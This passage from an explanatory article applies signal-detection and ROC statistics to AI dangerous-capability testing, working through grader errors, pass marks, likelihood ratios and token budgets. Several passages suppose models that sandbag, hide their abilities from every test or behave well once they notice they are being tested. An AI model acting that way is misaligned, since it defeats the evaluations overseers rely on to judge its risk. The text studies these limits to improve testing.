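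For a false-alarm rate of 10%, k is 1.28 and Φ(2.5 − 1.28) is about 0.89. The hit rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 73%, which gives a d′ of 0.62 + 1.28, or 1.90. A tester who measured only this pair and assumed equal variances would make the predictions in the third column:

| False-alarm rate | True hit rate | Predicted hit rate | d′ from the true pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 12% | 2.33 |
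| 1% | 46% | 33% | 2.22 |
| 10% | 73% | 73% | 1.90 |
| 50% | 90% | 97% | 1.25 |
| 75% | 95% | 99% | 0.96 |

A tester who needs a hit rate of 95% would expect a false-alarm rate of 40%, but the true figure is 75%. Improving the grader's judgment of real attempts would barely help. Even if the grader recognised all of them, the hit rate could not exceed 0.8 + 0.2F, where F is the false-alarm rate, so a 95% hit rate would still require a false-alarm rate of at least 75%.

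Allowing unequal variances corrects part of the error. A z-ROC line through the true points at false-alarm rates of 1% and 10% has a slope of 0.69 and predicts a false-alarm rate of 58% for a 95% hit rate. That is closer to the true rate of 75%, but the slope would also suggest that the model's successful attempts vary widely in quality, when in this example they vary no more than the negatives.

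A better solution is to record refusals and unfinished runs separately. The tester can then report that 20% of the positive runs contained no real attempt and that the grader has a d′ of 2.5 on the rest. This doesn't work for a sandbagging model that writes plausible wrong answers, because nobody can tell which runs to set aside.

### Three kinds of post

The same problem arose earlier in content moderation. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook checked whether human labellers treated different groups of users alike. Each labeller decided whether a post broke the rules on bullying, and the team used an expert's verdict as the reference label.

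The team did not want to compare groups by their error rates, because those depend on how many easy posts each group writes. A group that posts "Happy birthday!" very often will have a low false-alarm rate however labellers treat its borderline posts. The team instead used the equal-variance model to estimate the implied threshold, the probability that a post exactly at the labeller's cut breaks the rules. In terms of d′ and c, the formula is:

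odds at the cut = base-rate odds × exp(c·d′)

If labellers apply the same standard to two groups, the implied thresholds should match. But Bakalar and colleagues point out that the method gives wrong estimates if posts fall into three types: obviously harmful, obviously harmless and ambiguous. The signal then has three peaks, and the model allows for only two. Their case is hypothetical, with no measurements or figures, but a constructed example shows how large the error can be.

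Suppose two groups each write 200 ambiguous posts, half of which break the rules. Labellers remove 69% of the ambiguous posts that break the rules and 31% of those that don't, so the labellers' true implied threshold is 50% for both groups. Each group also writes 100 obviously harmful posts, which labellers always remove. The groups differ only in how many obviously harmless posts they write, which labellers always leave up. One group writes 100 and the other writes 9,900.

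| | Group with 100 harmless posts | Group with 9,900 harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 0.3% |
| d′ | 2.04 | 3.76 |
| c | 0 | 0.86 |
| Estimated implied threshold | 50% | 34% |
| True implied threshold | 50% | 50% |

The analysis would wrongly suggest that labellers removed the second group's posts on weaker evidence. The easy posts would again distort the result, even though the team adopted the method to prevent this. Bakalar and colleagues kept the simple model instead of a more flexible version that lets the parameters vary with each case's characteristics, because the simple model was easier to apply to many labelling tasks.

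A capability test with many blank or nonsensical answers could mislead testers in the same way. Testers can check for this by removing the obvious cases and repeating the analysis. If the implied threshold changes a lot, the statistical model does not describe the data well.

### Goodness of fit on rating counts

With rating data, testers can check normality by comparing the observed counts with those the fitted model predicts. The chi-squared statistic is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over every score in each class. A scale with R levels gives 2(R − 1) independent counts. The unequal-variance model fits R + 1 parameters (R − 1 cuts, plus the mean and spread of the positives), which leaves R − 3 degrees of freedom.

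The unequal-variance model therefore always fits three-level ratings perfectly, so testing it requires at least four levels. For the five-point grader, the test has two degrees of freedom. The statistic is below 0.2, which gives a p-value above 0.9, so the counts give no reason to doubt the model.

The five-point grader's scores also give little reason to prefer the unequal-variance model. A mixture in which 85% of the competent answers have a mean of 2.3 and the other 15% score like incompetent ones fits them too, with a p-value of at least 0.4. Both models predict a false-alarm rate of about 68% at a hit rate of 95%. They differ more at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, where the unequal-variance model predicts a hit rate of 23% and the mixture 18%.

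With small samples, the test seldom detects even a large mixture. Suppose a grader scores runs from the worked example's mixture on a five-level scale, and the four cutoffs between levels give false-alarm rates of 2%, 10%, 30% and 60%. With 100 cases of each kind, the test would reject the unequal-variance model about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if the model were true. Rejecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 3,000 cases of each kind.

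Whether the undetected error matters depends on how testers use the fitted line. With these cuts, the line correctly predicts a false-alarm rate of about 75% at a hit rate of 95%, a point not far beyond the most lenient cut. But when extended to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it predicts a hit rate of 34%, while the true rate is 22%.

With very large samples, by contrast, the test can reject the normal model even when its errors are small. For Hanley's exponential pair, a straight z-ROC line is wrong by about one percentage point at most. With the same four cuts and about 20,000 cases of each kind, the test would still reject the normal model four times in five. An automated grader can produce that many scores cheaply. Hanley argues that a significance level cannot settle whether data are close enough to binormal, and that the analyst has to judge the size of the departure. A tester can do this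 by reporting the largest gap between the observed and fitted rates over the range of pass marks that might be used.

### Curvature and quantile plots

A bend in the z-ROC is another sign of non-normality. A scale with R levels gives R − 1 useful points, so detecting a single bend requires at least four levels. The z-ROC of the worked mixture is S-shaped. Its slope is 0.86 between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, falls to 0.48 between 20% and 50%, and rises to 0.68 between 75% and 90%. Detecting all three parts requires at least five levels with widely spaced cuts. The four cuts in the sample-size example give slopes of 0.66, 0.50 and 0.50, which look like one slight bend. Because the points share cases, a bootstrap interval for the change in slope is safer than the p-value from an ordinary regression.

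A quantile plot compares a sample's sorted scores with those expected from a normal distribution, and normal data fall near a straight line. The assumption to test is that the positives are normal on a scale where the negatives are normal, and plotting raw scores doesn't test this. An analyst first converts each score to the normal deviate of its rank among the negatives, which makes the negatives normal by construction, and then plots the converted positives. This plot contains much the same information as a z-ROC. With a five-level score it has only four useful points, so it is most useful for continuous or finely graded scores.

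The plot also works poorly for good graders. With a d′ of 2.5 and 100 negatives, about half of the positives typically score higher than every negative. Those positives have no position on the converted scale, so the plot gives no evidence about the shape of the upper half of the positive distribution.

A gap between the regression slope and the maximum-likelihood ratio of the spreads, like those in Cacioli's temperature study, is a less direct sign of non-normality. He concludes that the base model's evidence was closer to normal than that of the instruction-tuned models, but his own figures point the other way:

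| Model | Gap on TriviaQA | Gap on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The largest gaps belong to the base model, although his choice of bins may have contributed to them.

### How well real data fit

The best argument for the normal model is that it has fitted many kinds of data. Swets collected ROC curves from experiments on vision, memory and animal learning, and from medical imaging, weather forecasting and other practical fields. The z-ROCs were nearly straight, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. In a vision experiment with a six-level scale and nearly 1,200 observations, the goodness-of-fit p-values for four observers were about 0.70, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.60. The p-value was above 0.20 for 11 of the 12 radiologists who rated scans from 136 patients on a five-level scale.

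This evidence has limits. For the psychology and imaging data, Swets chose curves with enough trials to show little random variation, and he judged some fits by eye. Many curves also pooled several people's ratings. The fit for a lie-detection study was poor at both ends, which Swets suggests could be due to low accuracy and a sample of only 45 observations. None of the data came from language models. Human observers rarely refuse a large share of the trials, so these data are weak evidence that the normality assumption holds when refusals are mixed with other responses.

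### What the alternatives still assume

An empirical ROC curve needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution, but it requires independent cases that resemble the ones the test will be used on. It also gives no detail beyond the most extreme scores, so with 100 negatives it can't estimate the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Hanley suggests a simple summary, the percentage of negatives that score below the median positive. It doesn't assume normality or average over the whole curve. At a pass mark of 5, the five-point grader passes half of the competent answers and rejects 98% of the incompetent ones, so its summary is 98%.

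An evaluator can also keep the fitted curve without choosing a scale for the raw scores. Hanley describes a program, LABROC, that ranks continuous scores, divides them into as many categories as possible and fits two normal distributions to the counts. This method assumes that the z-ROC is straight, but not that the raw scores are normal.

A logistic model replaces the normal curves with logistic ones, which look similar but have heavier tails. Hanley sees no obvious statistical advantage in either model for rating data and expects them to be equally robust if both allow asymmetric ROC curves. That holds in the middle of the data, where the two models nearly coincide, but their tails differ greatly. The next table shows what several methods predict for the worked mixture. The two models with equal spreads use only the true rates at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the unequal-variance line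 also uses those at 1%.

| Method | False-alarm rate at a 95% hit rate | Hit rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spreads | 40% | 12% |
| Logistic, equal spreads | 44% | 2% |
| Normal, unequal spreads | 58% | 26% |
| Empirical curve, 100 cases of each kind | About 75%, with a standard error of 12 points | No estimate |
| True values | 75% | 22% |

The normal and logistic models with equal spreads both pass through the measured point, so that point can't be used to choose between them. Their predictions differ by only four percentage points in the first column but almost fivefold in the second. Only negatives that score in the second column's range can show which tail is right.

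A mixture model can describe refusals directly, but evaluators must assume how many groups there are and what shape each group's score distribution has. The worked example also assumes that non-attempts score exactly like negatives. If evaluators record which runs were refusals, they can measure how common refusals are and how they score, instead of inferring both from the overall score distribution. Hanley suggests a similar model for medicine, where different subtypes of a disease might explain some of the extra variation among positive cases.

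The bootstrap measures the uncertainty of whichever curve an analyst chooses, but it keeps that curve's assumptions, so it does not replace any of these models. If the normal model is wrong and the analyst fits it to every resample, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true hit rate.

### Single-point indices that claim to need no model

Some researchers try to avoid distributional assumptions with an index called A′ ("A-prime"), which estimates the area under the ROC curve from one pair of rates. If H is at least as large as F, the formula is:

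A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

The formula for A′ is based on two straight lines, which run from the measured point to the bottom left and top right corners of the plot. The area below these lines must lie under any ROC curve that passes through the point and never gets steeper from left to right. Two triangles above the lines may lie partly under the curve, and A′ adds half their combined area to the area below the lines.

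A′ became popular because it appeared to need no assumptions. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited the main papers on A′ and a related measure of bias. In a sample of 40, 28 used one of the measures to analyse data, and 25 of those justified the choice by saying that the measure made no distributional assumptions or was "nonparametric".

But treating A′ as a fixed property of an observer assumes a particular ROC curve, the one along which A′ stays constant. Macmillan and Creelman show what that curve implies by rewriting the formula:

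A′ = ½ + ½p(1 − 1/α²)

Here p is the proportion correct when the two classes are equally large, and α² is the odds ratio. When discriminability is low, the curve resembles that of two logistic distributions. When discriminability is high, 1/α² is close to zero and A′ is nearly a rescaled percent correct, which corresponds to two rectangular distributions. For Grader A, p is 0.85 and α² is 36, so A′ is 0.913. Without the α² term, it would be 0.925.

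Percent correct itself implies an unusual ROC curve. If a grader were right 80% of the time at every pass mark and the two classes were equal in size, its hit rate would always exceed its false-alarm rate by 0.6. The slope of its z-ROC would rise from 0.57 between false-alarm rates of 5% and 20% to 1.76 between 20% and 35%. The z-ROCs that Swets collected, by contrast, are nearly straight.

For the five-point grader, A′ changes with the pass mark, though relatively less than d′ does. It is 0.86 at a pass mark of 5, 0.87 at 4, 0.85 at 3 and 0.82 at 2, with the same grader and answers throughout. The area under a full ROC curve does not depend on a single pass mark because it uses all of them. Macmillan and Creelman credit David Green with showing in 1964 that this area equals the proportion correct of an unbiased observer in a two-option forced-choice test, whatever the distributions.

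A single pair of rates still limits the possible area under the curve (AUC). If the curve never gets steeper, the smallest possible area is ½(1 + H − F), and the largest is 1 − 2F(1 − H) when H is at least 0.5 and F is at most 0.5. For Grader A, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.96. Choosing a single value requires either an assumption about the distributions or data from more pass marks.

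## From a test score to a verdict on a model

In the ROC curves so far, each case was an answer, a request or a run. A release decision concerns a whole AI model, so the matching curve would treat each model as a case, but evaluators can rarely draw such a curve.

### Why models rarely yield an ROC curve

Few models are known to be dangerous, because confirming a dangerous capability takes an expensive trial or a specially constructed model. If a test ranked five known dangerous models above five known harmless ones, that would be good evidence that it can tell them apart, since a test that ranked models at random would do this only once in 252 times. But flagging all five dangerous models would still be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 48%.

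Models are also related to one another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used six models in its main experiment, three successive versions from each of two developers. Five related models whose results correlated at 0.5 would provide about as much information as 1.7 unrelated ones. Newer models are also better at most tasks, so if the dangerous models are mostly the newest, almost any test will rank them on top, and ranking models by release date alone would give an AUC near 1.

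Dangerous capability is also a matter of degree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract and that evaluators have to rely on proxy tasks. For example, they can test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, because they can't observe whether it would help an amateur build a bioweapon. Moving the line between dangerous and harmless relabels the models near it, which changes the hit rate even if no score changes. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to agree on the threshold while designing the test, so that experts don't debate it after seeing the result.

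### Detection by level of danger

Bova and colleagues estimate a model's place on a scale of danger instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. Their estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the detection rate is k at every level, the estimate for a model well above the bottom of the scale is on average about 1/k too low. They call this bias positive, but it is negative by their own formula.

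The paper illustrates the resulting delay on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5 and models that become one unit more dangerous per time step. It compares two sets of tests, one of which detects danger at four times the rate of the other. Its figures imply rates of about 2 and 0.5. The lag is the average time between crossing the threshold and detection, counting only crossings that the tests eventually detect.

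| | Missed entirely, strong tests | Missed entirely, weak tests | Lag, strong tests | Lag, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate at every level | Almost never | Just under 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% | Just under 0.5 | 1.27 |
| Same drop, threshold moved above it | Over 80% | Over 80% | About 1 | About 1 |

The weak tests' lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when their coverage gets worse, because the crossings they would have detected late now go undetected. A developer who tracked only the lag would think that testing had improved. Concentrating tests at the top of the scale doesn't solve the problem. When Bova and colleagues swapped the rates, so that the tests were weak below level 6 and strong above it, the estimate fell far behind the models before the models reached the threshold. The researchers recommend dividing effort between severe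 dangers and dangers just above the current estimate.

The numbers are illustrative and depend on strong assumptions: there are no false alarms, the detection rates are known, and detections at different levels are independent. Under these assumptions, adding tests always reduces the chance of a miss. Independence fails if a single cause defeats every test. If 10% of dangerous models hid their ability in every test, the strong tests in the second row would miss about 18% of crossings instead of 9%, and further testing could never bring the figure below 10%.

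### Choosing a pass mark

The best pass mark depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of error does. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation may lose its credibility through false alarms before a real danger appears.

Accepting more false alarms can reduce misses considerably, even when the test is weak. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a constructed example of people who check work after their automated checker fails. Raising their false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors they detect from 21.5% to 50.6%. Both pairs of rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.86, which means the checkers flag more work but are no better at telling errors from correct work.

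To find the best pass mark, an evaluator needs the likelihood ratio of each score, which is how much more probable the score is if the capability is present than if it is absent. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A base rate of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.25, so a score with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 1, or a probability of 50%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the cutoff that minimises expected cost:

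likelihood ratio at the pass mark = 1 / (L × odds before the test)

Here L is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a harmless one.

In the constructed example that follows, scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless models and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for dangerous models. These are the values used earlier for the unequal-variance model. The base rate of dangerous models is 20%.

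| L | Likelihood ratio at the pass mark | Pass mark | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.89 | 47% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 24% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.2 | −0.41 | 5% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.04 | None | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, no score has a likelihood ratio as low as 0.04, so the rule flags every model and the test has no effect on the decision. If the base rate were 2% instead of 20%, the same cost ratio would give a usable pass mark of 0.56.

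Few developers could state the base rate or the cost ratio with confidence. The base rate for a new generation of models is a judgment, since the share of earlier models that were dangerous may be a poor guide to the next one. The cost ratio compares a possible catastrophe with a delayed product. If developers write both down before the test, outsiders can at least see which values would justify a given pass mark.

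### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A positive result has a likelihood ratio of H/F, so it is strong evidence only if false alarms are rare. The ratio for a negative result is (1 − H)/(1 − F), which is low only if misses are rare. A test can do one of these jobs well and the other badly, as two invented tests show:

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 99% |
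| False-alarm rate | 1% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 60 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.40 | 0.017 |
| Chance of danger after a positive result, from 20% | 94% | 38% |
| Chance of danger after a negative result, from 20% | 9% | 0.4% |

Most capability tests resemble the strict one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task conclusively establishes a capability, so evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. This one success shows that the task is feasible, but it is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. The more people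 help, the less of the success can be credited to the agent.

Even a success can be a false alarm if the model lacks the capability the test is meant to detect. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model asked to exploit a vulnerability in a piece of code. If the vulnerability was in the training data, the model may reproduce a known solution from memory without being able to find new ones. Cutting off internet access stops the model from looking up the answer but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

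Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Evaluators have to specify the risk, construct a similar or easier task, and draw out the model's best performance on it. If the model fails the task, its failure supports an upper bound only to the extent that the evaluators drew out its best performance.

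Bova and colleagues' model has no false alarms, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result equals the chance of a miss. For an AI model at level 10, a clean result from the strong tests whose rate drops above level 6 reduces a 20% chance of danger to about 2%. A clean result from the weak tests reduces it only to about 9%.

### Cheap screening before expert testing

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of test. Developers would run cheap, open benchmarks on every model often during development. Models with high scores would go to specialists for closed testing, which can use sensitive details that a public benchmark has to leave out. The proposal depends on benchmark scores being correlated with scores from the closed tests. Barrett and colleagues expected this correlation but wanted researchers to check it.

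Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. The benchmark has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The experts have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are unrelated to the benchmark's.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 80 |
| Sent on by the benchmark | 19 | 24 |
| Flagged by the experts | 17.1 | 1.2 |

With screening, the experts test 43 models instead of 100, and the average number of dangerous models missed rises from 2 to 2.9. If the benchmark missed only models that the experts would also have missed, screening would add no misses. But the experts' approval would then be weaker evidence than it appears, because both stages would miss the same models.

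A model that the benchmark flags but the experts clear still has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.8% for a model that the benchmark clears. The order of the results matters less than each model's odds of being dangerous when it entered the second stage.

The benchmark should have a much lower pass mark than a test used to decide on release. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to an expert test, while a miss can put a dangerous model on the market. The cost ratio L is therefore higher at this stage than for the final decision.

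### How far a low score can lower the odds

The table of pass marks has an empty cell because the spreads are unequal. The next table gives the likelihood ratio for individual scores in that example, and the resulting probability that a model is dangerous if that probability was 20% before the test. For comparison, the last two columns assume that dangerous models' scores also have a standard deviation of 1.

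| Score | Likelihood ratio, unequal spreads | Chance of danger | Likelihood ratio, equal spreads | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 18% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.27 | 6.4% | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| −1 | 0.15 | 3.6% | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| −1.6 | 0.135 | 3.3% | 0.0055 | 0.14% |
| −3 | 0.23 | 5.5% | 0.0003 | 0.01% |

With equal spreads, each drop in the score makes danger less likely, without limit. With unequal spreads, the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.135, so no score can reduce the odds by more than about 7.4 times. If dangerous models have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ greater than 1, the general formula is:

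lowest likelihood ratio = (1/σ) × exp(−μ² / [2(σ² − 1)])

The ratio is lowest at a score of −μ/(σ² − 1), which is −1.6 here. Below that point, the ratio rises again as the score falls, which shifts the evidence back towards danger, because the wider distribution has a heavier tail. Few models would score that low, since only about 5% of the harmless ones fall below −1.6, so the flattening above that point matters more in practice.

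A developer who wrongly assumed equal spreads could release many more dangerous models than intended. In this example, with a cost ratio of 100, the equal-variance model gives a pass mark of −0.61 and predicts that 0.4% of the models that score below it are dangerous, but the true figure is 3.6%.

The limit also affects how much weight to give a wide margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) says that an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs a large margin of safety, because later changes, such as better supporting software, could make it dangerous. A margin does protect against such improvements. But if capable models' scores vary widely, a model far below the pass mark may be almost as likely to be dangerous as one moderately below it.

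The size of the limit depends heavily on the spread. With a σ of 1.25, a low score could reduce the odds by a factor of up to 44, while with a σ of 2 the maximum is 3.9. Even with normally distributed scores from 100 models of each kind, evaluators would fail to distinguish a σ of 1.25 from equal spreads about 40% of the time, and they are unlikely to have that many models. If σ is below 1, the limit applies instead to how much a high score can raise the odds.

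A similar limit exists even if scores are not normally distributed. If a share s of dangerous models produces the same scores as harmless models, because they refuse or hide their ability, then no result can have a likelihood ratio below s. With s at 5%, even a test that catches every other dangerous model can reduce the odds of danger by at most a factor of 20, for example from a 20% chance to 1.2%. Running more tests of the same kind does not help if the same models evade them all.

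### What zero successes establish

Often the result is a count, such as no successes in 100 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, treat the claim of absence as a one-sided test. Evaluators choose a success rate p₀ that policy regards as unacceptable, then ask whether the data show that the model's true rate is lower. With no successes in n independent attempts, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

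p₀ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 2.95%. A rate that low may still be dangerous, because someone who tries 100 more times at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In a cyberattack, the attacker will often know immediately which attempt worked.

Testing several capabilities raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of the corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, 100 failed attempts at each would establish only that every success rate is below about 5.2%, and lowering that limit to 3% would take 174 failed attempts per capability.

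Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which updates the evidence after each attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. AISI has released a related tool, optstop, which stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims that a capability was absent rested on too few attempts for the policy thresholds those claims implied.

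This test gives an upper limit on the model's success rate, which the constructed example does not. But the 2.95% limit applies only to attempts like those in the evaluation. It may not hold with a different prompt, a larger budget or a model that stops sandbagging.

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Her main calculations concern how often a model produces harmful output, which depends on its willingness to comply as well as its ability. They compare two hypotheses, an unsafe model with a harm rate of p and an acceptable one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of no harmful outputs in n independent prompts is:

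[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

These are the numbers of prompts that a clean result needs to reduce the odds by a given factor:

| Reduction in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 items, so they can provide fairly strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would reduce the odds by a factor of about 14 at a harm rate of 1% but only 1.3 at 0.1%. The evidence is weaker when prompts are similar. If AdvBench consisted of groups of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1, it would be worth only about 153 independent prompts, and the factor of 14 would fall to about 2.

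Kaur claims that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when harm is common enough. That is correct, but both results can be evidence that a model is acceptable. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one would produce between two and three. A single harmful output is therefore also evidence that the model is acceptable, though weaker evidence than a clean result.

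A clean result also applies only to the kind of request the evaluators tried. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the user requests. The user requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match actual attacks.

Kaur's formula assumes that every unsafe model has the same harm rate, so more prompts can reduce without limit the odds that a model is unsafe. In the constructed example, if 10% of unsafe models instead behave like acceptable ones during testing, the 915 prompts that should reduce the odds by a factor of 100 would reduce them by a factor of only about 9. Kaur similarly argues that if a model realises it is being tested, and a single decision to behave well determines all its answers, extra questions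 cannot provide more evidence than that decision does.

Kaur's analysis extends to red teaming, in which people or programs search for ways to make a model fail. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models compared with acceptable ones. In her constructed example, if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by a smaller factor. In signal-detection terms, the attack success rate that many studies report is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. Kaur also warns that a hundred linked attempts by one expert make one campaign, and that evaluators who count them as independent trials will greatly overstate their evidence.

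Measuring the hit rate requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. If the model under test sandbags and the reference model does not, the measured hit rate will be too high.

### Failures that a larger budget turns into successes

Evaluators also create misses when they stop a test too early. McFadyen and colleagues measured this effect by letting models work with far more tokens than usual, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit up to 999 answers. The main experiment used five general benchmarks, none of which tests a dangerous capability:

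| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
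| HealthBench, medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The last figure is in the benchmark's own points. AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a much larger gain of about 25% for the two software benchmarks. That gain is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens, while the figures in the table are measured from the largest budgets that other evaluators commonly use.

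Two sets of cyber tests are closer to dangerous-capability evaluations. One contains 71 tasks in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. Models solved about 8% of these only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. The other is The Last Ones (TLO), a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a smaller budget would have recorded all these cases as failures.

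The effect is large enough to change a verdict. AISI estimated the human working time of cyber tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

If a developer's threshold were eight hours, a frontier model would fall well short with the smaller budget and exceed it with the larger one. Even the higher estimates may be too low. AISI found in earlier work that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on the 71 cyber tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

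Newer models gained more from a larger token budget, so a fixed budget can miss more capability with each generation. For models from the past year, the capability trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. A hit rate measured on an older reference model may therefore be too high for a new one.

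Some of the extra successes are not corrected misses, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with a task if any of its submissions was right, which also gives a guessing model more chances. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they did not. Part of the improvement on such a benchmark resembles the effect of a more lenient pass mark. This objection applies less to the cyber results, because a model is very unlikely to guess the hidden text and a real attacker would also get feedback from the target.

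AISI is now trying to define a minimum informative token budget for each test by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. As long as they do, a low score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

### Scores near the ceiling

When nearly every model does well on a test, a high score stops being useful evidence of danger. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes an early case. OpenAI was using LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that appeared in July 2024, to evaluate biological capabilities. By September, its o1-preview model had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

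Suppose dangerous models average 95% on a benchmark and harmless ones 93%, both with a standard deviation of 3 points. A score of 95% then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, so it raises a 20% chance that a model is dangerous only to 24%. Crossing the pass mark is therefore very weak evidence of danger, even though the mark is easy to apply.

A low score on such a test is still informative, because a dangerous model would rarely do badly on easy questions. With the same numbers, a score of 85% would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%, if the two spreads really are equal. But new frontier models seldom score that low, so the test can reassure us only about models that few people were worried about.

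Harder questions can restore some of a benchmark's lost ability to distinguish between models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed biology benchmarks with item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a group of difficult ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the team considers relevant to real-world risks. A developer who reports only the overall average could miss that change, because easy questions would keep the average high for both old and new models.

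A developer whose benchmarks are saturated can also decide from the base rate and the costs alone. Companies did roughly this in 2025 when they added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Under the cost rule, this is the right decision whenever no available test result could have lowered the odds that the model is dangerous enough to justify releasing it without safeguards.
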